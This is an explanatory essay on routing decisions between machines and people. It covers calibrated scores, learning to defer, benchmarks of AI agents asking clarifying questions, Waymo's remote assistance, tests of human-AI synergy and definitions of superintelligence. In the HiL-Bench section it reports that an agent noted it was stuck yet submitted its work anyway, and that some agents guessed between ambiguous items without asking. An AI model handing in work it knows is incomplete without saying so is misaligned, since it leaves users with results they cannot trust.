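A classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, usually reports a score with each answer, such as 0.95 for "dog". The scores are calibrated if answers scored 0.95 are right 95 per cent of the time. Suppose only 80 per cent of them are right. If the machine asks a person only when the score is below a threshold of 0.90, it never asks about photographs scored 0.95. Over 1,000 of these photographs it makes 200 errors, which cost $4,000. Asking a person about all of them would have cost $2,000, including the cost of the person's 50 errors.

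Nobody sees these errors at the time, because the photographs never reach a person. The requester can look for them by also sending a person a random sample of the confident cases. Checking 100 photographs with a yes-or-no question costs $100. If the person's errors are independent of the machine's, the check would produce about 23 disagreements, compared with nine or ten if the scores were calibrated.

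An underconfident machine wastes money by asking a person too often. If it reports 0.85 confidence on cases it gets right 97 per cent of the time, it spends $2 on asking to avoid an expected loss of 60 cents.

### Thresholds, interruptions and learning to defer

The simplest method uses one confidence threshold for every case, which assumes the person is equally reliable on all of them. But a photograph too dark for the machine may also be too dark for her. If the machine has a 60 per cent chance of being right and she has a 62 per cent chance, asking her costs a dollar and gains 40 cents' worth of accuracy.

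Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research took the person's situation into account in "Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces" (1999). His program LookOut read a user's e-mail and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule an appointment. It could do nothing, ask her, or go ahead and open the calendar. Horvitz's method gives each outcome a value, weights the values by their probabilities and picks the action with the highest total. With invented values, where *p* is the probability that she wants the appointment, the comparison looks like this:

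| Action | She wants it | She doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask her | 6 | −2 | 8*p* − 2 |
| Open the calendar | 10 | −10 | 20*p* − 10 |

The program should do nothing when *p* is below 25 per cent, ask between 25 and 67 per cent, and act above that. Suppose she is busy, so that being asked takes off two more points whether or not she wants the appointment. Asking is then worth 8*p* − 4, so there is no range in which it is the best choice. The program should do nothing below 50 per cent and act above it. Horvitz also had LookOut learn how long people took to read messages of different lengths, so that it could wait until the user had probably finished.

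Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in "Predict Responsibly" (2018), goes further by changing the machine itself. The system has a classifier, which answers, and a rejector, which decides whether to use that answer or pass the case to a person. Training counts this loss for each case:

loss = (1 − *r*) × [machine is wrong] + *r* × [person is wrong]

Here *r* is 1 if the rejector passes the case to the person and 0 if it doesn't, and each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The classifier's errors on those cases therefore add nothing to the loss.

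A requester could instead train one model to answer and a second to predict whether the person will be right, then let whichever is more confident decide. Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), object that the first model then can't adapt to the person's strengths and weaknesses. Their example has two groups of cases and an expert who is good at the larger one. Here is a version with invented numbers, in which the model is too simple to learn both groups well:

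| Share correct | 700 scans of adults | 300 scans of children |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 95% | 60% |
| Model trained alone | 95% | 55% |
| Model trained with the rejector | 50% | 90% |

The model trained alone learns about adults, because most of the scans show adults. Even if the system then sends every child's scan to the person, it gets only 845 of the 1,000 right. The model trained with the rejector learns about children instead, and the person handles the adults' scans. Together they get 935 right. Without the person, this model would get 620 right, compared with 830 for the first, so a requester who picked the model with the better test score would end up with the worse hybrid. This advantage depends on the model being unable to learn both groups.

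To learn where a person errs, the rejector needs many of her past answers, which are expensive to collect. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) trains the classifier and the rejector separately to cope with limited data, despite Mozannar and Sontag's objection. Its rejector also chooses among several people instead of making a yes-or-no decision. What a rejector has learned about a worker becomes less accurate as she tires or improves.

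### Do AI agents ask for help?

A photo classifier has the whole case in front of it before it decides whether to ask a person. An AI agent may start with a vague instruction and detect that information is missing only halfway through the task, or never. It also has no ready-made score for the chance that it has interpreted the request correctly, and it can't apply the rule until it detects that it could be wrong.

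In early tests, language models rarely asked clarifying questions. Their average score for doing so in *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) was 24.2 per cent, and 12 older models scored under 10. Four of the newest models at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62 and 81. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67, but almost any addition to the request, even a word limit, lowered its score.

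Those tests concerned assistants replying to a request. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues tested agents in the middle of a job. They removed or muddled three to five necessary pieces of information in each of 300 software and database tasks. One task, for example, asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could send questions to a tool named *ask_human*, which supplied the missing information if the question addressed one of the gaps and otherwise returned "irrelevant question". Another language model played the human, so the test measured whether agents ask but not how people answer.

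The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask.

| Model | Database, all information | Database, must ask | Software, all information | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
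| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The fall is so large partly because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without help, and because an agent that closed three of four gaps still failed. A missed gap is less likely to ruin an ordinary job. The share of gaps the agents asked about is a better guide. It ranged from 14 to 61 per cent on database tasks and from 24 to 36 per cent on software tasks.

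The models failed in different ways. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and seldom noticed that anything was missing, so in the rule's terms they overestimated *m*. Gemini asked more on the database tasks, but its questions were often too broad. Claude sometimes noted in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway, so even a correct estimate of *m* did not lead it to ask.

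Asking every question at the start would not have solved the problem, because many gaps become visible only when the agent looks at the data. Claude's questions covered 11 per cent of the gaps when it had only the description of a database task, and 61 per cent when it could also explore the database.

But waiting has a cost too, as Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, found by varying when agents received a missing piece of information. They used 84 incomplete tasks and supplied the answer after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the expected number of steps. On one set of tasks, which involved using software tools, the success rates (again, at least one success in three attempts) were as follows:

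| Answer arrives | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the steps | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

A "goal" is what the agent should produce, and an "input" is where its data should come from. An agent that misunderstands the goal builds every later step on the mistake, but it can sometimes find the right data by exploring. Some of these figures rest on very few tasks. Gulati and colleagues also claim that any answer after the halfway point is worse than no answer, but in their own code-repair results, agents that learned of a missing rule after 90 per cent of the steps had a success rate of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for those that never learned of it.

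When the same researchers let three models decide for themselves when to ask a question, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through a session and Claude halfway through, which is far too late to ask about a missing goal.

Two other studies suggest that the problem is widespread. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), five models worked from incomplete or conflicting instructions and asked no questions in 82.2 per cent of 2,250 attempts. But some of those instructions still named the object and where to put it, so the agent may not have needed to ask.

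*EgoUseBench* (2026) gave agents requests that could refer to more than one item on a website. The agent using a model called Terra ended with the right item in 23 of 28 runs. A review of those 23 found that in 20, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose, and that the agent had received a clarifying answer in only one. A benchmark that scores only the final choice counts such a guess as fully correct. Choosing at random between two items would succeed in about 14 of 28 runs, however, so Terra's guesses may have been better than the reviewers' label of "unresolved" suggests. For a cheap item that the buyer can return, guessing at that success rate may be the right decision under the rule.

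Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions. They gave it 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and took away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, with a bonus at the end for the share of gaps it had found. After training, it solved more tasks, and training on database work helped with software work and vice versa. Leaving the bonus aside, a question earns points on average if it has more than a 25 per cent chance of being relevant and new. A developer who thinks this threshold allows too many interruptions can raise the penalty.

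### A reviewer with a queue

So far we have treated the cost of asking a person as fixed, as if someone were always free to answer. Suppose instead that one reviewer handles an average of 60 cases an hour when busy. Cases arrive at random, and some take longer than others. Under the standard model for such a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is 1/(60 − *a*) hours, where *a* is the average number of arrivals per hour.

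| Arrivals per hour | Average time per case |
|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes |
| 50 | 6 minutes |
| 55 | 12 minutes |
| 58 | 30 minutes |
| 59 | 60 minutes |

If a reviewer can handle 60 cases an hour and 58 arrive, she is still idle for about two minutes an hour, yet a case waits so long in the queue that it takes half an hour on average from arrival to decision. This is because random arrivals sometimes come in bunches, and a reviewer with almost no spare time takes very long to clear a bunch. At 60 or more arrivals an hour, the queue keeps growing.

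The best threshold therefore depends on how long the queue is. Suppose that each minute of delay costs 10 cents. At 50 arrivals an hour, the six-minute delay adds 60 cents to the $1 call, and the threshold in the earlier example drops from 0.90 to 0.87. At 58 arrivals an hour, the delay adds $3, and the threshold drops to 0.75. A machine that is 80 per cent sure should therefore ask the reviewer at 50 arrivals an hour but answer for itself at 58.

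Even this adjustment is too small, because each extra case also delays the others. Going from 50 to 51 arrivals an hour adds about 40 minutes to the combined wait of the cases that arrive in an hour. Going from 58 to 59 adds 30 hours, worth $180, or nine times the cost of a wrong answer. An agent that counts only its own wait will ask too often, so a program has to set the threshold for all agents that share a reviewer. The same problem limits the total output of any system whose work a person must review.

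When a reviewer doesn't have time for every doubtful case, she should get the ones where she improves most on the machine, which may not be the ones where the machine is least sure. For example, a photograph that the machine would get right 70 per cent of the time and she would get right 95 per cent of the time is a better choice than one where the figures are 50 and 55 per cent.

### VizWiz: a person answers every question

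VizWiz, a phone application that Jeffrey Bigham and colleagues introduced in 2010, sent blind people's photographs and spoken questions about them to Mechanical Turk workers. It didn't have to choose between machine and person, because software at the time couldn't answer most of these questions. This meant that *m* was close to zero and asking a person was nearly always worth the money. The difficulty was getting answers quickly, so VizWiz began recruiting workers while the user was still taking her picture, and kept them busy with old questions until hers arrived. In a trial with 11 blind users, the first answer took a little over two minutes on average.

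A VizWiz user decided when to ask and waited for the answer herself, so she could judge whether it was worth two minutes. She could also weigh the stakes, since a mistake about the colour of a shirt matters less than one about a bottle of pills. But she couldn't check the answer against the picture. VizWiz helped by sending her replies from several workers as they came in, and workers could tell her that a photograph was too dark, so she could take another.

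AI models can now describe most photographs in seconds, so a similar service today would have to decide which questions still need a person. If a model misreads a label and its answer is worded with confidence, a blind user has little reason to ask for a second opinion.

### Driverless cars: the vehicle decides when to ask

Kamar wrote in *Hybrid Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2016) that self-driving cars needed a driver who paid continuous attention and corrected the system's mistakes. Companies now run cars with nobody at the wheel, and a car that meets an ambiguous scene can send a question to someone in an office. That person doesn't have to watch the road, but can help only when the car sends a question.

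Waymo, the largest American operator, calls this remote assistance. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 people were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one person for every 43 vehicles. Their tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving while it waits for an answer, and it can reject the advice.

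In an early 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo reported that a car may send a question to staff even when it could confidently proceed, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers. Asking early reduces waiting, which is also why AutoMan posted more tasks than it was likely to need. But it adds to the staff's workload if they start reading questions that the car then withdraws.

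The other companies' letters describe different ways of handling a slow or missing answer:

- Aurora's driverless trucks should carry out a safe manoeuvre if nobody replies, such as pulling off the freeway.
- Zoox monitors how busy its staff are. It can call in more of them, move requests to another centre, or reduce the number of cars available to passengers, which lowers the number of questions.
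- Tesla's staff take requests from a queue. As a last resort, they can drive the car themselves at up to 10 miles an hour.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that none of the seven companies Markey questioned would disclose how often its cars receive remote help. Without that figure, outsiders can't calculate how close the remote staff are to the workload at which waiting times rise sharply. In his *Written Testimony* to a Senate committee, Waymo's chief safety officer, Peña (2026), described nearly 200 million miles driven without a human behind the wheel but did not mention remote assistance. At the same hearing, the company disclosed that some of its remote staff work in the Philippines.

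The Senate report discusses latency at length. Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between car and office, and Waymo's is typically 150 milliseconds one way within the United States and 250 from abroad. That difference would matter if people were steering the cars remotely, but they are reading and answering questions, which takes seconds, so the number of questions already waiting matters far more.

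A power failure in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 affected up to 130,000 electricity customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog, causing delays that added to the congestion.

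The queue formula assumes that cases arrive independently, but a power failure can leave many cars needing the same help at once. If 1,000 cars asked at once and 70 people each took 30 seconds per answer, the last car would wait about seven minutes. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some of the stopped cars were blocking others, so the order in which staff answered could matter as much as their speed.

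Waymo first told its cars to pull over and park. It then changed the software so that they would cross such intersections "more decisively", Smart Cities Dive reported. Under the rule, the threshold for a common and fairly simple scene should be lowered when the staff are overloaded, and Waymo's change did this. Whether the change was safe depends on how often a person's answer had stopped a car from making a mistake, and Waymo has not published that number.

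The person may also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Someone in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), but has not yet determined the cause.

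The car was already right to wait behind the bus before it asked a person whether the bus's signals were on. The basic rule assumes that every wrong answer does equal harm, but waiting needlessly behind a bus wastes a few seconds, while passing one wrongly could kill a child. Suppose the car estimates a 50 per cent chance that the signals are on, and the person is right 99 per cent of the time. After a "No", there is still a 1 per cent chance that they are on, which is far too high to justify driving on. A second "No" from another person would reduce that chance to about one in 10,000 if the two people's errors were independent, but they would not be if both were looking at the same poor image.

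Every company in the Senate report claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and Markey's office cites the bus as evidence against this. The claim is more believable when a person suggests a path, because the car can use its own sensors to check for a cyclist in the way. But when the car asks whether a bus has its signals on, it is already uncertain of its own reading and has little basis for overruling the reply.

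Remote assistance doesn't help when a car's software misclassifies a scene and registers no uncertainty. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. The state then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, as Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. If the software confidently classified the closed lanes as open, nothing would have triggered a request for help, and extra remote staff would have made no difference.

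## Measuring whether the combination beats its parts

A program can send people the right cases at the right time and still do worse than it would have done without them. Finding out requires scoring the people and the machine separately as well as together. Suppose that people working alone answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, a machine working alone answers 85, and the two together answer 80. The hybrid scores ten points more than the people alone, an improvement researchers call augmentation. Synergy would require it to beat the better of the two, but it scores five points less than the machine.

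A company with these results could truthfully claim that AI had raised its staff's score from 70 to 80, without mentioning that the machine alone would have scored 85. Augmentation is still the right measure when the machine is not allowed to work alone, for example because the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis. Otherwise a requester will usually want synergy, since she could have paid for the better of the two alone.

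Some researchers call synergy "complementarity". *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it as a yes-or-no property, which a team has if its error on a set of cases is lower than both the person's and the machine's. The definition applies to a specific task, set of cases and interaction procedure, so the same person and machine may have synergy under one procedure but not another.

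### What an evaluation has to compare

An evaluation should score people alone, the machine alone and the hybrid on the same cases, with equal time and money for each. If people get two minutes for a question on their own and ten with the machine's help, the hybrid's advantage may come from the eight extra minutes. Similarly, if the hybrid spends $1 a question on a worker and 5 cents on the model, the machine alone should have $1.05 to spend, which would pay for 21 attempts or a long check of its own work.

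Even when a hybrid beats both parts, the gain may not come from human judgement. A program that stops to ask a person also has to isolate a question, write it out and consider a second opinion, and any of these might help. An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to find out what that part contributed. Here, the tester sends every human call to another AI model and changes nothing else. With invented scores, the results might look like this:

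| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| People alone | 70 |
| Machine alone | 85 |
| Hybrid | 88 |
| Hybrid, with another model answering the human calls | 87 |

The hybrid scores three points higher than the machine, but two of those points remain when the hybrid runs without asking people any questions. Human judgement therefore adds one point, and the requester can decide whether that is worth $1 a question.

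Some calls to humans don't suit this test. Another model can guess whether a traveller would approve a payment, but the permission has to come from her. If a program needs a new photograph of a shop front, no model can take one, so the person's contribution is clear without an experiment.

Ranking the versions by accuracy alone can also put them in the wrong order. Suppose a machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, five of them severe, and a hybrid makes 60, one of them severe. An ordinary error costs $20, a severe one costs $10,000, and the person in the hybrid is paid $1 for every case.

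| | Ordinary errors | Severe errors | Human calls | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 45 × $20 = $900 | 5 × $10,000 = $50,000 | $0 | $50,900 |
| Hybrid | 59 × $20 = $1,180 | 1 × $10,000 = $10,000 | $1,000 | $12,180 |

The hybrid is less accurate but costs less than a quarter as much. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) recommend composite measures of this kind for fields such as radiology and bail decisions, and want researchers to report how long a task takes and what it costs. For a system with a queue, the longest waits matter as well as the average, because a few very long ones can make the system useless for urgent work.

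Rare errors are hard to measure, however. A test of 200 cases would have a 37 per cent chance of containing none of this machine's severe errors. To be 95 per cent confident that a hybrid makes fewer than one severe error in 1,000 cases, a tester would need about 3,000 cases with no severe errors. Experiments with human participants are seldom that large, so there is often little evidence for or against the claim that people catch rare, severe errors.

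### What experiments found before and after generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone did a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier results, of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They kept 74 of the 5,126 papers they started with, which described 106 experiments and supplied 370 comparisons.

Hedges' *g* puts different scores on one scale. It is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. If a test's standard deviation is ten points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of five points. On average, hybrids scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. AI therefore helped people on average, but a requester would have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

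The average conceals large differences between the experiments:

| Comparison with the better of the two alone | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks (choosing among fixed options) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (producing open-ended content) | +0.19 |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The gain for creation tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between creation and decision tasks probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often mixes parts that need insight with routine parts that a machine can fill in. But in most of the decision tasks, the person and the machine each did the whole job, and then the person chose between their answers.

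In more than 95 per cent of the hybrids, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. A program that makes a human call works the other way round, taking the person's answer and deciding what to do with it, so the results are of limited use to someone designing such a program. Only three experiments divided the task between person and machine in advance. Their average gain was small (*g* = 0.22) and, with only four comparisons among them, could easily have arisen by chance.

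*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of the experiments behind the 2024 figures tested classifiers and came before today's leading language models. Vaccaro and colleagues hoped that generative AI would bring more synergy because it suits creation tasks.

Their update has not confirmed this hope so far. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combine 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, which hardly overlap with the earlier set. Hybrids beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people or AI alone by 0.35. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

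The figure for synergy comes from a small part of this evidence, because only 54 of the 451 experiments in the analysis also tested the AI alone. The other 88 per cent could show augmentation, but not whether the combination did worse than the AI alone. Those 54 may also differ from the rest, perhaps because researchers are more likely to test the AI alone when they expect it to do well.

AI agents carried out the update, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, and an agent running on another company's model rechecked 30 more. This second agent agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions based on abstracts and 83 per cent of those based on full papers. Models from different companies can share errors, as the earlier evidence on voting showed and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge. The update included only peer-reviewed experiments,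 so many of the models tested must have been out of date by the time the results entered the analysis.

More encouragingly for human calls, hybrids did better when the person and machine handled different parts of a task, whether compared with people alone or with whichever of the two did better alone. This is a correlation across experiments that differed in many other ways, and the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. But it fits their explanation of the losses in 2024.

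### How a person makes a good machine worse

The scores of 70, 85 and 80 can come from one person who does some sensible things and some harmful ones. Suppose that she answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, sees the machine's answers and makes the final choice. If her errors and the machine's are independent, the questions divide like this (the last column is invented to give a total of 800):

| Before she sees the machine's answer | Questions | Right in the end |
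|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 595 | 595 |
| Only the machine is right | 255 | 145 |
| Only she is right | 105 | 60 |
| Both are wrong | 45 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 |

In 45 cases she gave up a right answer for the machine's wrong one, which researchers call overreliance. In 110 cases she kept a wrong answer although the machine was right, which is underreliance. With the machine's help she corrected 145 of her wrong answers and lost 45 right ones, so her score rose from 700 to 800. This was still below the 850 the machine scored alone, because she corrected 60 of its errors but rejected 110 of its right answers.

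The underlying problem is that she can hardly tell when the machine is wrong. When they disagreed, she accepted its answer 57 per cent of the time if it was right and 43 per cent of the time if it was wrong. Telling her to trust it more would help, but if she trusted it completely, the hybrid would only match the machine's score of 85. For the hybrid to beat the machine, she has to be right in more than half the cases in which she overrules it. At present she is right in 60 of 170, or 35 per cent. If she always knew which answer to believe, the hybrid would score 95.5, well above the machine alone.

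Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study from 2020–2023 that shows both outcomes. It used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people's changes spoiled four more of the AI's answers per 100 than they corrected, but with the birds they corrected 17 more than they spoiled. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. Arithmetic probably plays a part too, because the better the machine is compared with the person, the fewer errors there are to correct and the more right answers there are to spoil.

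Doctors have shown the same weakness with a language model. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises, physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for those who couldn't. That difference could have been due to chance, so the trial did not establish even augmentation, although the model alone scored 92 per cent.

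A newer diagnosis system influenced its users' decisions more. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), individual physicians corrected 35 to 47 per cent of their wrong diagnoses after seeing the AI's advice. The benefit was largest for extremely rare diseases, which physicians working alone were most likely to miss. But physicians sometimes replaced a correct diagnosis with the AI's wrong one.

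Other losses develop over time. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that people can step in needlessly, miss the unfamiliar case in which the machine needs help, and become less watchful after seeing many accurate outputs. A worker who has approved 500 correct answers in a row may approve the next one without reading it, but few studies last that long, and a short experiment is unlikely to detect the decline in attention.

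### Where synergy has appeared

Synergy is more likely when someone can say in advance where it should come from. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) takes this point from earlier research and gives examples of possible sources of synergy, such as a person who has information that the machine lacks. It adds that with several people and machines, the result also depends on who answers first and how the system combines their answers.

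*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a clear case of a combination beating its parts. Participants decided how much stock to order in three simulated scenarios. In every setup, a conventional optimisation program first made a recommendation. Then a person decided, a language model decided, or the model advised a person who decided. The setup with all three scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for the better of the other two. This 10 per cent gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the people who decided without the language model still had software to help them, and the experiment can't show whether a second language model would have done as well as the person in making the final decision.

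*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* came closer to answering that question, using more than 2,000 written descriptions of patients. Groups that combined physicians with language models made more accurate diagnoses than single physicians, single models, groups of physicians and groups of models. The comparison with groups of models is similar to an ablation because it replaces the physicians with more models. If models tend to make the same mistakes and physicians make different ones, adding a physician can help even if she is less accurate than the models. The cases were written summaries, though, so someone had already examined the patients and recorded the findings.

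### What the Human Tool experiment compared

Human Tool, a framework in which an AI agent leads the work and calls on a person for help, has had one controlled test. Tang and colleagues asked 16 people to make travel plans and 16 others to outline stories. Each person did two similar tasks, one with Human Tool and one with an ordinary chat system, in which the person led and asked the AI for help. Both systems used OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, with the same travel or writing tools and the same limits on time and turns.

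| | Human Tool | Ordinary chat | Difference in points | Increase over ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel-plan accuracy | 86.72 | 72.66 | 14.06 | 19.4% |
| Story score | 68.38 | 58.56 | 9.82 | 16.8% |

Tang and colleagues report a story gain of 14.35 per cent, but they divided the difference by the higher score. For travel they divided by the lower score, which is the usual method. That method gives a story gain of 16.8 per cent, so the mistake understated their result.

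Both differences are larger than chance would normally produce, even with 16 people per task. A language model scored the stories, which could have biased the scores towards the version that a language model had led. But 20 human raters who compared the stories in pairs also preferred the Human Tool versions, by 61 per cent of comparisons to 37. The story writers also reported about 20 per cent less mental effort. The travel planners reported less effort too, but that difference could have been chance.

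The experiment compares two hybrids, since a person and GPT-4o worked together in both versions. It suggests that the pair did better when the model organised the work and the person answered its questions. Tang and colleagues don't describe a condition in which people or the agent worked alone, so their results can't establish synergy. Human Tool achieved synergy if the agent alone would have scored 80 on the travel plans and people alone less than that, but if the agent alone would have scored 90, involving a person made the plans less accurate. The lack of an agent-only condition is especially important because Tang and colleagues designed the framework in response to the 2024 meta-analysis, which found losses when the machine was stronger than the person.

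The experiment cannot show how much the human answers contributed either, because the agent that could call on people also had a profile of each participant, a method for dividing up the task and rules for conducting the conversation. Participants credited the step-by-step guidance. An ablation could keep these features but have another model answer the agent's questions in the participant's place, after reading the participant's profile.

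That test would need a better measure of success for the travel plans. Software checked whether each plan met the stated conditions, such as staying within the budget and using real flight numbers. A model that invented the traveller's preferences might produce a plan that passed every check but that she would hate. She would have to rate the plans herself, without knowing which one used her answers.

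### What to test again when the model changes

A person who improves one model may harm the next without changing anything she does. Suppose that she is right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and that her errors are independent of the machine's. When the two disagree, she overrules the machine in half the cases in which she is right and a tenth of those in which it is right. This makes her a much better judge of the machine than the person in the earlier example. For every 1,000 questions, her effect on three successive models would be:

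| Machine alone | Errors she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70 | 24 | 84.6% |
| 90% | 35 | 27 | 90.8% |
| 95% | 18 | 29 | 93.9% |

The reviewer stops being useful once the machine's accuracy reaches about 92 per cent. She could stay useful for longer by overruling it less often, but she would first have to learn which mistakes the new model makes. Those mistakes may also be harder to spot, because a better model tends to fail on difficult questions, which people often get wrong too.

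A new model can also make people more useful. If it acts as the orchestrator and asks clearer questions, the same worker may give better answers. A requester therefore can't assume that an old result is now too favourable or too harsh, and should repeat most of the comparisons:

- **The machine alone.** This is usually the cheapest test to repeat. It needs fresh cases, because the new model may have seen the old ones in training.
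- **The hybrid.** People react to what a model shows them, and a new orchestrator asks different questions, so old human answers rarely carry over. They can if workers answered fixed questions without seeing any machine output. The tester can then replay the stored answers, as TurKit does.
- **The ablation.** The model that stands in for the person should be the best one available at the price. A human contribution that last year's substitute could not match may be easy for this year's.
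- **Cost, delay and severe errors.** A new model may ask for help more or less often, which changes the queue, and its rare errors may be of a different kind.

When a new model is introduced, evaluators can usually reuse the old score for people alone if the task and the workers are the same. But if the workers have started consulting the new model themselves, testing them again no longer measures people alone, and the old score may be the only such measure available.

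## Whether a system of people and machines could be a superintelligence

A radiologist and a program that together read scans slightly better than either does alone have synergy, but nobody would call the pair a superintelligence. Synergy compares a hybrid with its own parts, while "superintelligence" compares it with other minds and organisations. People who use the word don't all have the same comparison in mind, which accounts for some of their disagreement. At least three standards are in use:

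- The system does better than any individual person.
- The system does better than any existing organisation.
- The system does vastly better than any current cognitive system, whether a person, a machine or an organisation, across many very general domains.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set the third standard in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Pablo's *Collective superintelligence*, an encyclopaedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform every current system. Bostrom ties the threshold to performance in the early twenty-first century, so no organisation of that period can meet it, because it would have to vastly outperform itself.

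The answer for a large firm or for the scientific community therefore changes with the standard:

| Standard | An aircraft manufacturer | The scientific community |
|---|---|---|
| Better than any individual | Yes at designing airliners, no at chess | Yes at most research, no at anything that needs an answer in a minute |
| Better than any other existing organisation | Perhaps at designing airliners, no in general | Probably at basic discovery, no at running a factory |
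| Vastly better than any current cognitive system | No | No, because it is one of the systems that set the threshold |

Even the first standard is harder to meet than it looks. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, accepts that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But it argues that if a company the size of Microsoft had played the board game Go in 2010 by letting its strongest player choose the moves, it would have played only about as well as he did, which was not well enough to beat the world champion. In an actual chess game, Garry Kasparov beat a worldwide team that voted on its moves.

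### Faster, more or better

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence gets its power from the number of its members and the way they work together. The third form is quality superintelligence, which Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* defines as a system at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom compares its advantage over people to people's advantage over other animals.

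*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, uses baking to explain the difference. A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. A bakery that hires 100 ordinary bakers will produce more cakes, but the first cake will take as long as before and taste the same.

A collective does best on work that its members can do in parallel. If the task is to find a single fact on the internet, a person who thinks and types ten times as fast will find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately will find it only a little sooner than one, when the luckiest of them succeeds. The reading-group notes conclude that a fast mind could do anything a comparable collective could do, at least as well. In response to the objection that a group has more varied knowledge, they argue that one fast system could try the varied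 approaches in turn.

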